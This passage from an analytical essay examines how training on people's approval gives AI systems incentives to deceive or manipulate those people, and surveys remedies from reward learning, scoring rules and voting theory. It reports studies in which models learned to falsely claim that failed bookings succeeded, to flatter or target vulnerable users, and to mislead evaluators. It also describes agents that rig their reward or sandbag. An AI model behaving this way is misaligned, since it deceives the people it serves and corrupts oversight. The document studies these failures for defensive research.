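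Their opening example has three voters and a simple majority. In the planner's case, three departments vote on whether to adopt it. The planner will suit exactly one department, and each is equally likely to be the one. That department will gain 1.1 and the other two will lose 1 each. Without evidence, every department expects (1.1 − 1 − 1)/3 = −0.3, so all three vote no. If a test revealed which department the planner suits, the other two would still vote it down.

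But suppose the test only identifies one department that the planner does *not* suit. Each of the other two then has an even chance of being the winner, so it expects a payoff of (1.1 − 1)/2 = 0.05 and votes yes. The planner is therefore always adopted, by two votes to one. Before the test, each department's expected payoff is −0.3, compared with 0 if the planner were rejected, even though each votes sincerely and correctly on the evidence it has.

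Alonso and Câmara prove that if the politician needs k votes to win, and k is short of unanimity, the test can leave at most k − 1 voters better off on average than if they had voted on their initial beliefs. If k voters did gain, the politician could make the test slightly less informative, keep their votes and win more often. With five voters and a simple majority, at most two can gain, so at least three gain nothing or lose. They lose whenever the politician's best plan has to target different coalitions. This can happen even if all the voters would agree once they knew the facts.

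Unanimity removes this problem, because the test must then convince every voter, and no voter ends up worse off on average than with no test. If all the voters rank the possible states of the world in the same order, and would agree on the decision if they knew the true state, unanimity is at least as good for every one of them as any weaker requirement. But it may block proposals that most voters would have been right to accept. Alonso and Câmara also consider having the voters promise to reject any proposal that hasn't had a fully informative test, but a majority would want to break that promise after a good but imperfect test.

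These results assume that voters share the same initial beliefs and have no private information, and that the persuader finds the best possible test. An AI system that writes summaries of its own work may be much less effective than that persuader, but it may also have options that the model rules out, such as omitting a bad result.

### Systems trained on users' ratings

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training for approval produces such behaviour. The researchers trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, with other language models playing the users. In each round, the latest version of the model talked to these simulated users, and the researchers then trained it on conversations with especially good or bad ratings.

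After safety training, the model behaved well at first in nearly all the settings, but within a few rounds it learned harmful ways to earn good ratings. In one setting, users asked it to book something and the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and gave poor ratings when told about it, so the model learned to report that the booking had gone through. In a setting that resembled therapy, it learned to encourage users who wanted to hear that drug use or violence was acceptable.

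Williams and colleagues then made only some of the simulated therapy users willing to reward such encouragement. Even when these users were 2 per cent of the total, the model learned to recognise them and encouraged them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A system that can do this could concentrate on the voters who are easiest to influence, and an average over all users would hardly show the effect.

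The remedies they tried worked poorly. They mixed ordinary safety data into the training data, up to 75 per cent of the total. Scores on standard safety tests improved, but most of the harmful behaviour remained. They also used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The booking assistant then stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of making them, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

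The experiment is limited because it involved no real people. The researchers wrote the prompts that made some users reward bad advice, and they concede that one of their settings, in which the user acts on the advice before rating the chatbot, is unrealistic. They argue that the result matters as long as a small minority of real users give such ratings. They also note that paid annotators are harder to target because the model usually knows nothing about them. Stakeholders who work with a planner every day don't have that protection, since the planner can learn about them.

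### Systems that convince evaluators of wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They chose tasks with known right answers so they could compare what people approved with what was correct. One task was to answer a question about a long passage and argue for the answer, and the other was to write a program. They trained a model for each task and asked people to judge its outputs from before and after training. The 35 evaluators for the reading task had three minutes per answer, and the 10 for the programming task had ten minutes per program.

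Human approval rose after training, while correctness barely changed. Evaluators also accepted many more of the wrong outputs.

| Task | Source of the training reward | Rise in approval, percentage points | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Model of human judgements on this task | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading | Model of general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% |
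| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, for its wrong answers and contradicted itself less often. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the few tests an evaluator had time to write. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, correctness improved and the model misled people far less often.

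A later reanalysis weakened this apparently strong evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reading model had seen only the first few hundred tokens of each passage. In roughly 86 to 88 per cent of cases, this wasn't enough to work out the right answer. The reward model hadn't seen the passage at all, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but couldn't check it.

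With the original set-up, Chandna and colleagues reproduced the finding that reward rose while accuracy fell. This pattern disappeared when they repeated the experiment with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full passages, and accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training. It also disappeared when they used the newer model with shortened passages, but accuracy stayed close to chance. They didn't repeat the human evaluations, rerun the training for the programming task or test the other reward model. They also don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. Carroll had also co-led the experiments with simulated users.

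In a reply printed with the forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, Wen and colleagues defend their choices as realistic. They argue that many developers cut long inputs to save computing power and that real evaluators don't have time to check a long article.

The reanalysis doesn't change the finding that people in the original experiment accepted more wrong answers, but it does show that the result depends on conditions a careful developer would avoid when training a model to answer reading questions. The model could raise its reward by being right when it had the full passage, but with only a fragment it could do little except sound right. A stakeholder who has to judge a planner from the planner's own summaries is much like the reward model that never saw the passage. And if stakeholders disagree about values, they have no answer key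 for checking how often the system misled them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A commercial system has gone wrong in a similar way. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI describes answers that not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

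The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, according to OpenAI's account, quoted in Willison (2025). It also included other changes, such as to the model's memory, and each had looked beneficial on its own. Together, OpenAI explains in a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the changes had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

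Users' approval also failed as a check before the release. Some of OpenAI's testers felt the model was slightly off, but users rated it well in comparison tests, and *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the company decided to launch because of these ratings. The comparison tests served as an endorsement vote, and the voters were probably sincere in saying they liked the answers they had just read. But a thumbs-up after one reply is weak evidence of whether a person would want an adviser who always agrees with her.

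This is OpenAI's early assessment of its own mistake. The company wrote only that each change "may have played a part", so nobody outside it can tell how much the new reward contributed. The episode is evidence that ratings can favour behaviour that users reject on reflection, but it doesn't show that the model changed what anyone wanted.

### How far AI systems can move people's views

The best evidence that AI systems can change sincere reports comes from experiments on persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI system or a person for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers measured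 the shift against a control group that chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

| Persuader | Shift towards the position, in points | AI system's lead over this group, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI systems therefore moved people by about 13 points on average. A shift of that size would take the stakeholder at 5 to roughly 6.3 on the planner's scale from 0 to 10, and the median would move with her. Across the first two experiments, 48 per cent of people who had opposed a position supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human. In a separate experiment, AI systems were more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for charity.

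Much of the AI systems' advantage seems to come from the quantity of information. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI system to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had been coached on how the AI had beaten them. This suggests that the systems persuaded people mainly by supplying information, as the researchers had prompted them to do. However, agreement ratings don't distinguish a change in someone's beliefs from a change in their values.

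The experiments measure what AI systems can do when instructed to change people's minds, so they also don't show that a planner trained on stakeholders' reports would start trying to change them unasked.

### Selection without intention

One might object that a planner doesn't intend to manipulate anyone. It was trained to produce plans, and manipulation seems to require intent.

But training can favour a behaviour without any such intention. Suppose the planner leaves failed plans out of a random 1 per cent of its progress reports, and stakeholders rate those reports half a point higher on average. If β, the strength of optimization, is 10, the extra half point multiplies the odds of a selective report by about 150, so such reports rise from 1 per cent of the total to about 60 per cent. The calculation includes neither a model of what stakeholders think nor a plan to change it. The harmful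 strategies in Williams and colleagues' model also arose through random variation.

Carroll and colleagues distinguish incentive from intent. A system has an *incentive* to influence people if doing so increases its reward in training. It has *intent* if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective. An incentive doesn't guarantee the behaviour, since training may be too short or the data too limited for the system to discover it. Intent would make the behaviour more reliable, because a system that plans could find new ways to influence people when the old ones stopped working. The same reports produce the same median whether or not the system intended to influence them.

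Intent is hard to establish even when researchers can read a model's reasoning. Williams and colleagues let their trained model write out its reasoning before answering. It usually justified bad advice as for the user's own good, and sometimes wrote openly about manipulating the user. Such text may not reflect the process that produced the answer, so the researchers draw no firm conclusion from it.

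The evidence that optimization selects this behaviour is weaker than the argument that it could, and it is weakest for changes in preferences. Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, describes an earlier simulation by Evans and Kasirzadeh in which a simple recommender system learned to shift its users' political preferences, but the researchers had programmed the simulated users to become more polarised when they saw opposing views. For mistakes, the main experiment with human evaluators depended on a flawed set-up, and the GPT-4o episode had several possible causes. Hackenburg and colleagues measured real people's views before and after contact with an AI system, but nobody had trained that system on those people's reports.

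## Tools that remove the system's gain from influencing voters

A strategyproof rule removes a voter's reason to lie. A similar condition on the optimized system would remove its reason to influence voters, by ensuring that its behaviour doesn't affect which reward function the developer learns from them. The system could then raise its score only by better satisfying the preferences voters already had.

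This condition is stricter than strategyproofness, which allows a voter's report to change the result as long as the change never favours her. Under this condition, the system's behaviour must not change the expected result of the learning, whether or not a change would help the system.

### Reward learning that the system can't steer

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives two versions of the condition. In its example, a child chooses one parent to ask whether she should become a banker or a doctor, and adopts the answer as her goal. Banking is the easier goal and brings a reward of 10, while medicine brings 1. What the parents would say determines whether her choice of parent steers the learning.

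| What the parents would say | Expected goal if she asks her mother | Expected goal if she asks her father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, with an even chance of either career | Half banker, half doctor | Half banker, half doctor | Uninfluenceable |
| Each has an even chance of naming either career, independently | Half banker, half doctor | Half banker, half doctor | Unriggable but influenceable |
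| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Banker | Doctor | Riggable |

For the exact definitions, let h be the complete record of what the agent does and observes, and let e(h) be the average of the reward functions the process might settle on after h, weighted by their probabilities. The process is *unriggable* if, starting from any partial record, the expected value

Σ P(h | record so far, π) · e(h)

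is the same for every policy π the agent could follow from there. The sum runs over all complete records.

A process is *uninfluenceable* if the state of the world fixes the right reward function, or at least its probability, and the agent's actions only provide evidence about that state. In symbols, with μ ranging over possible worlds,

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h).

The process in the table's middle row fails this test. In one possible world, the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". If the child asks her mother, she becomes certain that banking is her goal, so it must be the right goal in that world. If she asks her father, medicine must be the right goal by the same reasoning. They can't both be right, so in that world her choice of parent determines her goal.

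Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If the set of possible worlds is rich enough, then for any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward function after every record. An agent that maximises expected reward would behave identically under both.

The equivalence can require very strange goals, which makes it less reassuring than it sounds. For the middle row, the equivalent process assigns the goal "1.5 times banking minus 0.5 times medicine" to the world where both parents say banker, and an even mix to the worlds where they disagree. These goals produce the correct averages, even though neither parent gave that advice.

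An unriggable process can also leave room for manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can press a button that swaps the rewards, so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. With or without the button, the agent is rewarded for a white win half the time, so the process is unriggable. But losing a chess game is much easier than winning one, so the agent presses the button and then loses on purpose.

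Uninfluenceability only prevents the planner from steering which reward function it learns. If the developer decides in advance that the reward is the stakeholders' average satisfaction rating, the condition is met because there is nothing left to learn, but the planner still gains by talking people into higher ratings. The condition helps only if the reward depends on what the planner does and not on what people come to think of its actions.

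### What a riggable process leads to

An agent with a riggable learning process may choose an action that is worse under every goal it might learn. In the table's last row, suppose that asking her mother lowers the child's score by 1 point under either goal. She still asks her mother, because that makes her a banker and gives her 10 − 1 = 9 points, while asking her father would make her a doctor and give her only 1. But a committed banker would get 10 points by asking her father and 9 by asking her mother, and a committed doctor would get 1 by asking her father and 0 by asking her mother.

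Armstrong and colleagues prove that an optimal agent never makes such a sacrifice if the process is unriggable. They also prove that the reward functions of any riggable process can be relabelled so that the optimal agent does make one. The relabelling changes which goal each record leads to but keeps the structure of the learning. A riggable process may therefore cause no visible loss, but only because its goals happen to have favourable values.

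An experiment with simple agents on a small grid showed this behaviour. The agent could fetch money, fetch a stethoscope or visit a parent, and each step reduced its reward by 0.1. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent learned not to ask. Without an answer, its goal stayed undecided between banker and doctor, so it could earn half the banker's reward by fetching the money. It scored 4.9 under this undecided goal, but −0.1 under the goal its parents would have given it. A planner trained in this way might also score higher by not asking its stakeholders what they want.

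Armstrong and colleagues propose having the agent learn from a counterfactual. An agent told to maximise "the reward that will be written in this envelope in an hour" can write the reward itself. If the instruction instead refers to what would have been written had nobody switched the agent on, the agent learns nothing about the answer by tampering. Formally, the designer picks a default policy and, in each possible world, uses the reward function that policy would have led to. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, so the designer has to decide a great deal in advance.

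### Preferences recorded before contact

In the simplest practical version, the designer asks the five stakeholders for their best points before any of them deals with the planner, stores the answers (1, 3, 5, 8 and 9), and scores the planner against their median, 5. If the planner runs at 8 and persuades the stakeholder at 5 to want 8, the stored median doesn't change, and the planner still misses it by three points.

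The designer has to measure what people want from a system they have never used, and a stakeholder who guesses 5 may find after a week that 5 means constant interruptions. The record also contains no opinions on kinds of plan that nobody had thought of. Measuring preferences before contact is hard for a widely used product, because earlier versions may have shaped the views of anyone the designer recruits.

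### Penalties for induced shifts, and path-specific objectives

A designer who wants up-to-date preferences can instead collect reports after contact and charge the planner for any change it caused. Let c be the planner's caution, m the median after contact, m₀ the median that would have emerged without the planner, and λ the weight of the penalty. The score might be

−|c − m| − λ · |m − m₀|.

A planner that runs at 8 while the median is 5 scores −3. If it persuades the middle stakeholder to want 8, it scores −3λ, which is worse than −3 if λ is above 1.

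The difficulty is that nobody can observe m₀ once the planner is in use. In their 2023 paper on manipulation, Carroll and colleagues describe an approach for recommender systems that estimates people's "natural shifts", meaning how their preferences would have changed without the recommender. If such an estimate is wrong, the penalty can reward the planner for changing people's preferences to match it. Suppose the designer's model puts m₀ at 7 when the truth is 5. A planner that runs at 5 and influences no one then incurs a penalty of 2λ, while one that runs at 7 and persuades the middle stakeholder to want 7 incurs none.

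It also penalizes honest help. If a representative record of past plans would convince the stakeholder that 8 is right, the planner loses 3λ by showing it to her.

*Path-specific objectives* leave influence out of the reward instead of penalising it. The planner's actions affect its reward both through the plans it makes and through the opinions of the people who judge them. In a proposal by Farquhar and colleagues that Carroll and colleagues summarise, the designer specifies a "delicate state", the parts of a person's state that the system should have no incentive to change, and how those parts would naturally develop. The system then trains as if its actions had no effect on them. In the example, the score becomes −|c − m₀|, which persuasion does not change.

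With the mistaken estimate of 7, this planner would run at the wrong setting but would gain nothing by changing anyone's mind. That is an advantage over the penalty. The disadvantage is that the planner also loses nothing by influencing people. If two styles of progress report are equally useful and one happens to make readers more anxious, nothing in training discourages that style.

The designer also needs a causal diagram that separates opinions from everything else, and Carroll and colleagues note that the right variables and arrows are often ambiguous. For example, a stakeholder who understands the planner better writes clearer instructions, which lead to better plans. The causal path to that benefit runs through her mind, so blocking that path removes the planner's incentive to explain itself, while leaving it open can also let some persuasion through.

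### Evaluators kept apart from the system

The designer could also leave the stakeholders' opinions out of training and have people who never deal with the planner judge its work, so that the planner gains nothing by persuading a stakeholder.

But the evaluators need evidence of what the plans did. If the planner writes the accounts they read, it can try to persuade them instead of the voters, and the experiments with human evaluators showed that a fluent wrong answer can convince people who lack the time to check it. Someone else therefore has to record the plans' effects, which takes a lot of work when those effects are slow or scattered.

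The evaluators must also want what the stakeholders want. An outsider who never has to wait while the planner asks permission may well put the ideal caution at 9. Where no ground truth exists, the designer can detect such a mismatch only by asking the stakeholders, whom the planner may already have influenced. The designer could compare the evaluators' views with those the stakeholders recorded before contact with the planner, but these have the weaknesses of any sealed record.

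### Eight ways to score a changing person

All these methods require first deciding which of a person's preferences should count if she changes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) adds such changes to the standard mathematical model of a system acting over time. At each step the person has a cognitive state θ, which covers her preferences, beliefs and moods. The system's action may change θ, and each θ has its own reward function. The paper compares eight objectives for the system.

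| Objective | How it judges the system's actions | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | By the person's preferences at each step | Pays for making her easier to please |
| Final | By her preferences at the end | Ignores her earlier objections to being changed |
| Initial | By her preferences at the start | Locks them in, and may still push her away from them |
| Natural shifts | By the preferences she would have had without the system | Gives no credit for improving on them, and may still reward influence |
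| Constrained real-time | By her preferences at each step, with no change to their natural course allowed | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic | By her current preferences, one step ahead | Allows quick forms of influence, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged | By one set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Needs a contested value judgement, and may still move her away from that set |
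| ParetoUD | By whether every set she could come to have favours the system over inaction | Often permits only inaction |

None of the eight objectives avoids both unwanted influence and excessive caution. In one of the paper's examples, Bob doesn't want a system to show him conspiracy theories but would want them if he became a believer. The first exposure scores −100 by his original standards, and each later one scores 100 by his new standards. Over three steps the real-time total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so a system that maximizes this total converts him. Carroll and colleagues argue that training recommender systems on clicks resembles this objective. They liken ordinary RLHF to the final-reward objective, because annotators judge a response after it has affected them.

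Scoring by initial preferences would protect Bob unless he was already a believer when the scoring began, in which case the system would work to keep him one. This kind of scoring can also lead a system to change people while appearing to obey them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, although the life wouldn't make him happy. A system that serves his initial ambition encourages him to become a poet. He then hates it, but the system keeps him writing poetry because it still scores his life by what he wanted at the start.

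The length of time over which the system optimizes also matters, but neither short nor long horizons are always better. Suppose a planner can't easily change its caution and loses 3 points a week for running above the median. During a four-week campaign of persuasion it would lose 2 more points a week, and after that the losses would end. The planner comes out ahead if it optimizes over seven weeks or more but not if it optimizes over six, so a short enough horizon removes its reason to run the campaign. A longer horizon helps against clickbait, because the benefit of clickbait comes at once and the loss of trust comes later. Carroll and colleagues mention that YouTube explored longer horizons partly for that reason.

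ParetoUD is meant to permit good influence without defining it. A policy qualifies only if it scores at least as well as inaction under every reward function the person could come to have. The system must then choose a qualifying policy that no other qualifying policy beats under one of these reward functions without scoring worse under another.

How much freedom the system has depends on where the caution setting would stay without its help. Suppose the stakeholder's best point is 5 but could become 8. If the setting would stay at 2, both of her possible selves prefer anything above 2 and below 8 to leaving it there, and the efficient choices run from 5 to 8. If the setting would stay at 5, her present self objects to every change, so the system may not make one.

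The comparison uses small invented examples. Each proves only that an objective can fail, so the comparison isn't an impossibility theorem. But it makes the designer's task easier than it is, by assuming that the designer fully knows people's possible reward functions, how those functions change and what inaction would mean. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers will have to choose between conservatism and difficult judgements about which influence is acceptable.

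### Frozen preferences and legitimate learning

The most serious objection to using recorded preferences is that people who learn something and change their minds are held to their old views. In Carroll and colleagues' example, a therapy chatbot trains on the preferences of a user named Charlie, who at that moment endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot keeps encouraging those patterns, although Charlie might have come to question them. Similarly, if a stakeholder whose recorded preference is 5 watches the planner fail and now sincerely wants 8, the system still uses 5.

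A defender of the method can reply that the designer has to freeze preferences only in the training score. People can still change their minds, and the designer can poll them again before the next round of training. Within a round, the planner gains nothing by changing anyone's preferences.

That isn't enough, because a new poll also records any changes the planner caused in voters' views. Carroll and colleagues make this point about periodic retraining. A person the system has locked into a view may sincerely report that she wants to keep it. If anyone optimizes the system for its results over several rounds, the incentive to influence voters returns in full.

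The reply is stronger if stakeholders get their information between rounds from a source other than the system. They could read a random sample of plans with independently recorded outcomes, discuss it among themselves, and then report their preferences. Those preferences could still change, but not through the influence of the system, which gains from changing them. I think this is the best available answer for a planner whose record other people can inspect. It works much less well for therapy or teaching, where the system is meant to change the person and she may learn what she wants only by using it. Somebody also still has to pick the sample and decide what counts as a fair summary, which also requires judging what influence is legitimate.

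### Forecasts that change the event

A designer might try to avoid the problem by giving the system a humbler job. Instead of rewarding the planner for approval, the designer could ask it to forecast whether the stakeholders will accept a proposal, and reward it for accuracy. A *proper scoring rule* is a formula that makes an honest probability the forecaster's best report. With quadratic loss, for example, a forecaster who reports r loses (1 − r)² if the event happens and r² if it doesn't. When the true probability is p, the expected loss is

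(r − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is lowest at r = p. The second term measures how uncertain the event is, and the forecaster can't do anything about it.

The argument treats p as fixed, much as a strategyproofness theorem treats a voter's type. But stakeholders who like to side with the winner may take the forecast into account. Suppose a report of r makes the probability of acceptance 0.2 + 0.5r. The expected loss then simplifies to 0.2 + 0.1r.

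| Report r | Probability that results | Loss from inaccuracy | Loss from uncertainty | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

The only honest report is 0.4, because no other report remains true once the forecaster announces it. The forecaster does best by reporting 0. That report is wrong by 20 percentage points, but it makes the vote more predictable, and the forecaster gains more from this than it loses from the inaccuracy.

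*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that this is the normal case. Every strictly proper rule fails in some world of this kind, even where the forecast has a weak effect and only one report is self-consistent. If the relation between forecast and event is drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution, the best report is almost never self-consistent unless it lies at an extreme. For quadratic loss and two outcomes, the error is at most half the strength of the influence, which here means 25 percentage points.

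With two outcomes, a designer who knows how strong the influence could be can make the error as small as desired. Oesterheld and colleagues do this with exponential scoring rules. In one simple version, the designer chooses K, and a report of r scores e^(Kr) · (1 + 1/K − r) if the event happens and e^(Kr) · (1/K − r) if it doesn't. In the example, the forecaster's best report becomes 0.4 + 1/K.

| Scoring rule | Best report | Probability that results | Error | Cost of a given misreport at 0.75, relative to 0.25 |
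|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Exponential, K = 10 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 148 |
| Exponential, K = 20 | 0.45 | 0.425 | 0.025 | about 22,000 |
| Exponential, K = 50 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.01 | about 72 billion |

As the last column shows, to bring the error down to one point, the designer must penalize the same mistake billions of times more heavily at a probability of 0.75 than at 0.25. A system trained on such a rule would have almost no reason to get the lower probabilities right. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any rule that achieves a small error must have stakes that vary exponentially in this way.

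With three or more outcomes, this remedy fails because no proper scoring rule can reduce the error below a minimum that rises with the strength of the influence. The remedy therefore applies to forecasts of an accept-or-reject vote, which has two outcomes, but not to forecasts of which of eleven caution settings the stakeholders will choose. In simulations with five outcomes and quadratic scoring, the average distance between the reported and actual probabilities was 0.10.

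Changing how the forecaster learns is easier than changing the rule. Suppose training treats the latest observed probability as fixed, moves the report to match it, and gives no credit for the report's effect. Starting from 0, the reports in the example move to 0.2, 0.3, 0.35 and 0.375, approaching 0.4. This training method is the forecasting counterpart of a path-specific objective, and it restores honesty without unequal stakes.

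An honest forecaster may still have a great deal of power. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper's AI system that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers react to the forecast, and forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent are all self-consistent, meaning each would be accurate if published. The step-by-step method moves down to 10 per cent if it starts at 50, and up to 90 if it starts at 70. Both forecasts are honest, but the starting point determines whether the bank is likely to survive.

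A forecaster can also influence people who use its forecasts to choose between options. For example, a designer may plan to adopt whichever of two proposals stakeholders are more likely to accept, where the first has a 60 per cent chance of acceptance and the second 5 per cent. If the forecaster is honest, the designer adopts the first, and the forecaster's expected quadratic loss is 0.24. If it claims that the first has no chance, the designer adopts the second and the expected loss falls to less than 0.05. Nobody tests the lie, because the first proposal never goes to a vote. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes to remedy this with zero-sum competition between forecasters. If two equally informed forecasters are each rewarded only for the difference between their scores, steering the designer to a predictable proposal helps both equally, so neither gains. The protection would presumably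 weaken if one knew more than the other or if they could collude.

### Forecasters who act after forecasting

A forecaster may also make a prediction and then make it come true. In *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) give the example of a company's internal prediction market on whether a product will launch successfully. Such a market might reward an employee who bets on failure and then sabotages the launch. They look for *principal-aligned* mechanisms, which never give a forecaster a reason to harm the person who pays for the forecast.

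Suppose a quadratic rule pays an employee 1 − (1 − r)² if a launch succeeds and 1 − r² if it fails, where r is the probability of success she reported. If she reported 10 per cent, she gets 0.19 for a success and 0.99 for a failure, so she gains 0.80 by sabotaging a launch that would have succeeded. Adding a bonus of 1 for success raises her payment for a success to 1.19 and leaves her payment for a failure at 0.99. Honest reporting is still her best policy because the bonus doesn't depend on her report. For every possible report, success now pays at least as much as failure.

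The cost grows with the number of forecasters because each one who could sabotage the launch needs a bonus. Shi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any principal-aligned mechanism with n forecasters must pay an amount proportional to n times what an ordinary mechanism would pay. They find a similar result when the mechanism must allow for uncertainty about what the principal wants.

A company launching a product knows which outcome it prefers, but five stakeholders voting on the planner's caution don't agree on one. If the designer adds a bonus for acceptance to the planner's forecasting reward, the planner no longer has any incentive to sabotage a proposal, but it now has a direct incentive to campaign for it.

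## How the designer selects a result by selecting the rule

Suppose the planner has influenced nobody and all five stakeholders honestly report their best points, which are 1, 3, 5, 8 and 9. The designer still has to turn these reports into one setting. Strategyproofness doesn't determine how, because many strategyproof rules give different results from the same reports.

### Artificial votes

Moulin's 1980 theorem describes the strategyproof rules for single-peaked preferences that use only the voters' best points and treat all voters alike. As *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* explains, the designer adds fixed ballots, called phantom votes, to the real ones and takes the median of the total. If the rule must also be efficient, so that no other setting would suit some voters better and none worse, n − 1 phantom votes are enough for n voters. Every placement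 of them gives a strategyproof rule, and there are no other strategyproof rules of this kind.

Artificial votes don't weaken the guarantee, because to a stakeholder each one is just another ballot that she can't change.

With five stakeholders, the designer has four artificial votes to place. The table shows what happens if each is at 0 or 10.

| Artificial votes at 10 | All nine votes in order | Median |
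|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 3, 5, 8, 9 | 1 |
| One | 0, 0, 0, 1, 3, 5, 8, 9, 10 | 3 |
| Two | 0, 0, 1, 3, 5, 8, 9, 10, 10 | 5 |
| Three | 0, 1, 3, 5, 8, 9, 10, 10, 10 | 8 |
| Four | 1, 3, 5, 8, 9, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 9 |

A designer who can guess the reports can therefore pick any stakeholder's best point, and the choice is easy to defend. For example, three votes at 10 and one at 0 set the caution as high as at least two stakeholders want it, and the designer could argue that a needless question does less harm than a bad plan.

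*Strategic voting on single-crossing domains* (Saporiti, 2007) calls such rules positional dictators, because the report at a fixed position in the order always wins, whoever made it. The paper studies a different restriction, under which voters can be lined up so that, for any two options, those who prefer the higher one all stand at the same end. Under this restriction, positional dictators are the only strategyproof rules that treat voters alike and respect unanimity. This family is smaller but still contains all five rules in the table.

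The designer can also place artificial votes between the ends, which requires knowing much less about the stakeholders. If all four artificial votes are at 7, the result is 7 unless every stakeholder wants more than 7 or every stakeholder wants less. The designer could present this as a consensus rule, under which the setting stays at 7 until everyone wants to move it in the same direction. By moving the four votes together, the designer can get any setting from 1 to 9.

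Requiring the rule to treat both ends of the scale alike would exclude three artificial votes at 10 and one at 0, but it would still allow several rules. If the stakeholders' best points were 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10, three symmetric arrangements of artificial votes would give different results. Votes at 0, 0, 10 and 10 would give 8, votes at 2, 4, 6 and 8 would give 7, and four votes at 5 would give 6.

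The family is even larger if voters mind a step up as much as a step down, as the five stakeholders do. *On Strategy-proofness and Symmetric Single-peakedness* (Massó and Moreno de Barreda, 2010) shows that the rule may then skip some results and still be strategyproof. For example, if the planner can't run between 4 and 6, the designer can round the median to the nearer of the two. A median stakeholder at 4.9 then gets 4, which she prefers to 6 because it is closer. If she minded too little caution more than too much, she might gain by reporting 5.1.

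*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* gives a general condition that helps explain this freedom. A rule is strategyproof exactly when it gives each participant her favourite from a set of results that depends only on the others' reports. Under the plain median, the stakeholder at 8 can move the result anywhere from 3 to 5, and reporting honestly gets her 5. With three artificial votes at 10 and one at 0, she can move it anywhere from 5 to 9, and reporting honestly gets her 8. Both rules give her the best result available to her, but the designer determines which results are available by choosing the rule.

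### Turning the axes

When there are two settings to choose, the designer can change the result just by asking about them differently. Suppose the planner has one setting for caution with money and another for caution with personal data. Three stakeholders have best points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), and each prefers results closer to her own point in straight-line distance.

One questionnaire has a separate question for each setting. The reports are 0, 4 and 0 for money and 0, 0 and 4 for data, so both medians are 0 and the result is (0, 0). Another has one question about how much caution the planner should have in total and one about how much more it should have with money than with data. The totals are 0, 4 and 4, with a median of 4, and the differences are 0, 4 and −4, with a median of 0. A total of 4 with no difference gives (2, 2). The second questionnaire rotates the axes by 45 degrees.

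Both rules are strategyproof. For any pair of perpendicular axes, the squared straight-line distance is the sum of the squared distances along each axis. A lie about one axis doesn't affect the median on the other, and on its own axis it either leaves the median where it is or moves it farther from the liar's best point. This is true at every angle, so the designer has more than two results to choose from. For example, turning the axes by 30 degrees gives about (1.7, 1).

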